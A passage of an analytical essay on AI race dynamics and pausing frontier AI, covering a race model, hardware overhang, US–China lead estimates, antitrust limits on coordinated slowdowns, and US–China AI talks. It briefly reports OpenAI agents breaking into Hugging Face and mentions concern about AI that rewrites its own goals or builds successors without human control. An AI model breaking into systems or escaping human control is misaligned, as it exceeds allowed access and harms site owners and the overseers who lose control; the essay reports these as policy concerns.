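The race in the model also happens only once. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, so a company that breaks a promise can lose its rivals' cooperation the next time. The model doesn't include treaties, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way for teams to leave a dangerous equilibrium. It also omits small accidents that might frighten everyone into slowing down.

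The model does include harm to everyone, since a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A shared danger is therefore not enough to end the race, but it should make high enmity rare. If a disaster means human extinction, a company that considers losing the market one-twentieth as bad as extinction has an enmity of 0.05, and any leader more than 0.05 ahead could choose total safety. A government that expects a rival to use superintelligence to dominate it forever might have a much higher enmity. The other danger is a mistake about *s*. The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas a real team could believe its system was 95% safe and be badly wrong.

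### Computing power that piles up during a pause

Even if everyone stopped together, chips could keep accumulating while nobody used them to train larger models. When the pause ended, developers could draw on this spare capacity, known as a hardware overhang, to make a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

Suppose governments stop frontier training for two years, while the computing power available for the largest training run keeps doubling every six months, as usual. That is four doublings, so the first run after the pause could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would probably have released several models of intermediate size, and people could have found the faults in each before the next one appeared.

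Altman used this argument in 2023 to defend developing AI sooner. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that short timelines were more likely to lead to a gradual transition because the overhang would be smaller. The same reasoning would favour making fewer chips, but OpenAI has since worked hard to get more of them built.

The overhang makes the leap larger but not earlier. In this example, the 16-fold run happens at about the same time as it would have anyway. Safety researchers have had two more years to prepare, but no intermediate models to study. Whether the pause was worth it depends on how much they could learn from the models that already existed.

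Governments could also shrink the jump in training compute after a pause. The pause might reduce it by itself, since companies would have less reason to buy chips for training, although they would still want chips to serve customers. Limits on chip production would reduce it more. The simplest measure would be to end the pause gradually. If a regulator let the largest training run double every three months, developers would need a year to reach the 16-fold level, and the regulator could stop them again if a model behaved badly.

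There is little evidence on how far technologies usually leap forward after a pause ends. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies other than AI that had jumped forward to catch up after a pause, and found no examples. That is only mildly reassuring, because few technologies depend as directly as AI does on computing hardware, which can accumulate while research is paused.

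A short delay creates hardly any overhang. At the usual rate of doubling, the computing power available to Anthropic would grow by about 17% during its six-week wait.

### How long the leads are

Altman's "huge" head start has shrunk to months. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six or seven months. These estimates depend on the tests used to compare the models, and Amodei has an interest in how large the lead appears.

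If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a six-week delay by every American company would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead, and a one-year pause would put the Americans six months behind. But Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because part of their speed comes from following American models. ChinaTalk estimates that their lag would roughly double without those models to follow.

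China may be further behind in hardware than in models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending the administration's export policy, said that Chinese efforts to build their own chips and related technology were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If he is right and the chip restrictions work, American companies could slow down for longer than the gap between models suggests. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes a new Commerce Department rule that also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, which they could otherwise rent abroad.

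An American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, a period that overlapped with Anthropic's wait. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic therefore has reason to fear that a delay will help Google before it helps anyone in China. The domestic race is easier to stop because Congress could require both companies to slow down at once.

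### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Without a statute, companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it did any good. A promise to train smaller models or release them later could look very similar. The European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements explicitly covers those that limit "technical development".

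Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the court held that the society could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Judges might treat a narrow agreement on AI differently, particularly one to share test results or set safety standards, but a company's lawyers could not be sure.

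Amodei argued in September that if companies slowed down together, they could do the safety work without losing commercial advantage or the American lead, though he expected some coordination to need government support. Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law or impose the limit itself. A promise by federal prosecutors not to sue would protect them less, because private companies and customers could still sue and claim three times their losses.

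Companies can already slow down on their own, as Anthropic has done, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law. The employees' open letter on pacing avoided the problem this way.

There are good reasons to keep some legal restraint on these agreements. The leading developers could use a safety pact to protect their position or keep prices high. Armstrong and colleagues' advice to reduce the number of competitors by encouraging teams to merge raises the same problem, since a merger between two leading laboratories would leave customers with less choice. An exemption could reduce the danger by covering only specified limits for a fixed period, with officials present at meetings.

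### Washington and Beijing

American law can't bind a Chinese laboratory, so the race objection, as applied to countries, can be overcome only by an agreement between them or by a lead so large that the leading country could afford to lose some of it. The US government has shown little interest in slowing down under either condition. Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (Trump and his officials use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.) At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

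His position is not entirely consistent. According to a Fox News report that Mint cites, he said after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that they both wanted regulations, but he did not say which ones.

The two governments had held their first dialogue on AI two months earlier, in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

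On 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the talks to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in command. None of these aims would require either country to develop AI more slowly.

Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when an incident was serious enough to tell the other country about. He gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to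 focus more narrowly on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It might also build some trust, which would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be near the most the relationship allowed. He said China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits.

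Trump and Xi reached one understanding about restraint when they met on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi spoke of ensuring AI "remains under human control". VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement restricts a use of AI, so both countries can keep making their systems more capable.

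In China, state media have supported talks while objecting to American restrictions. A *China Daily* editorial of November 2026 argued that cooperation should come first and competition should have limits. It accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

Senior Chinese experts have been clearer about a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI* reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests, but he wanted companies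 to be required to report incidents.

Gao and Gong were not announcing government policy, but their remarks make it hard to argue that China would follow if American companies slowed down first. Their remarks leave more room for a narrow agreement, because Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals is close to Amodei's concern about AI that builds its successors without human control. The two countries would still have to recognise such a system in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

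It is unclear whether the governments are still talking. *United Daily News* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. In December, however, *Free Press Journal* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.
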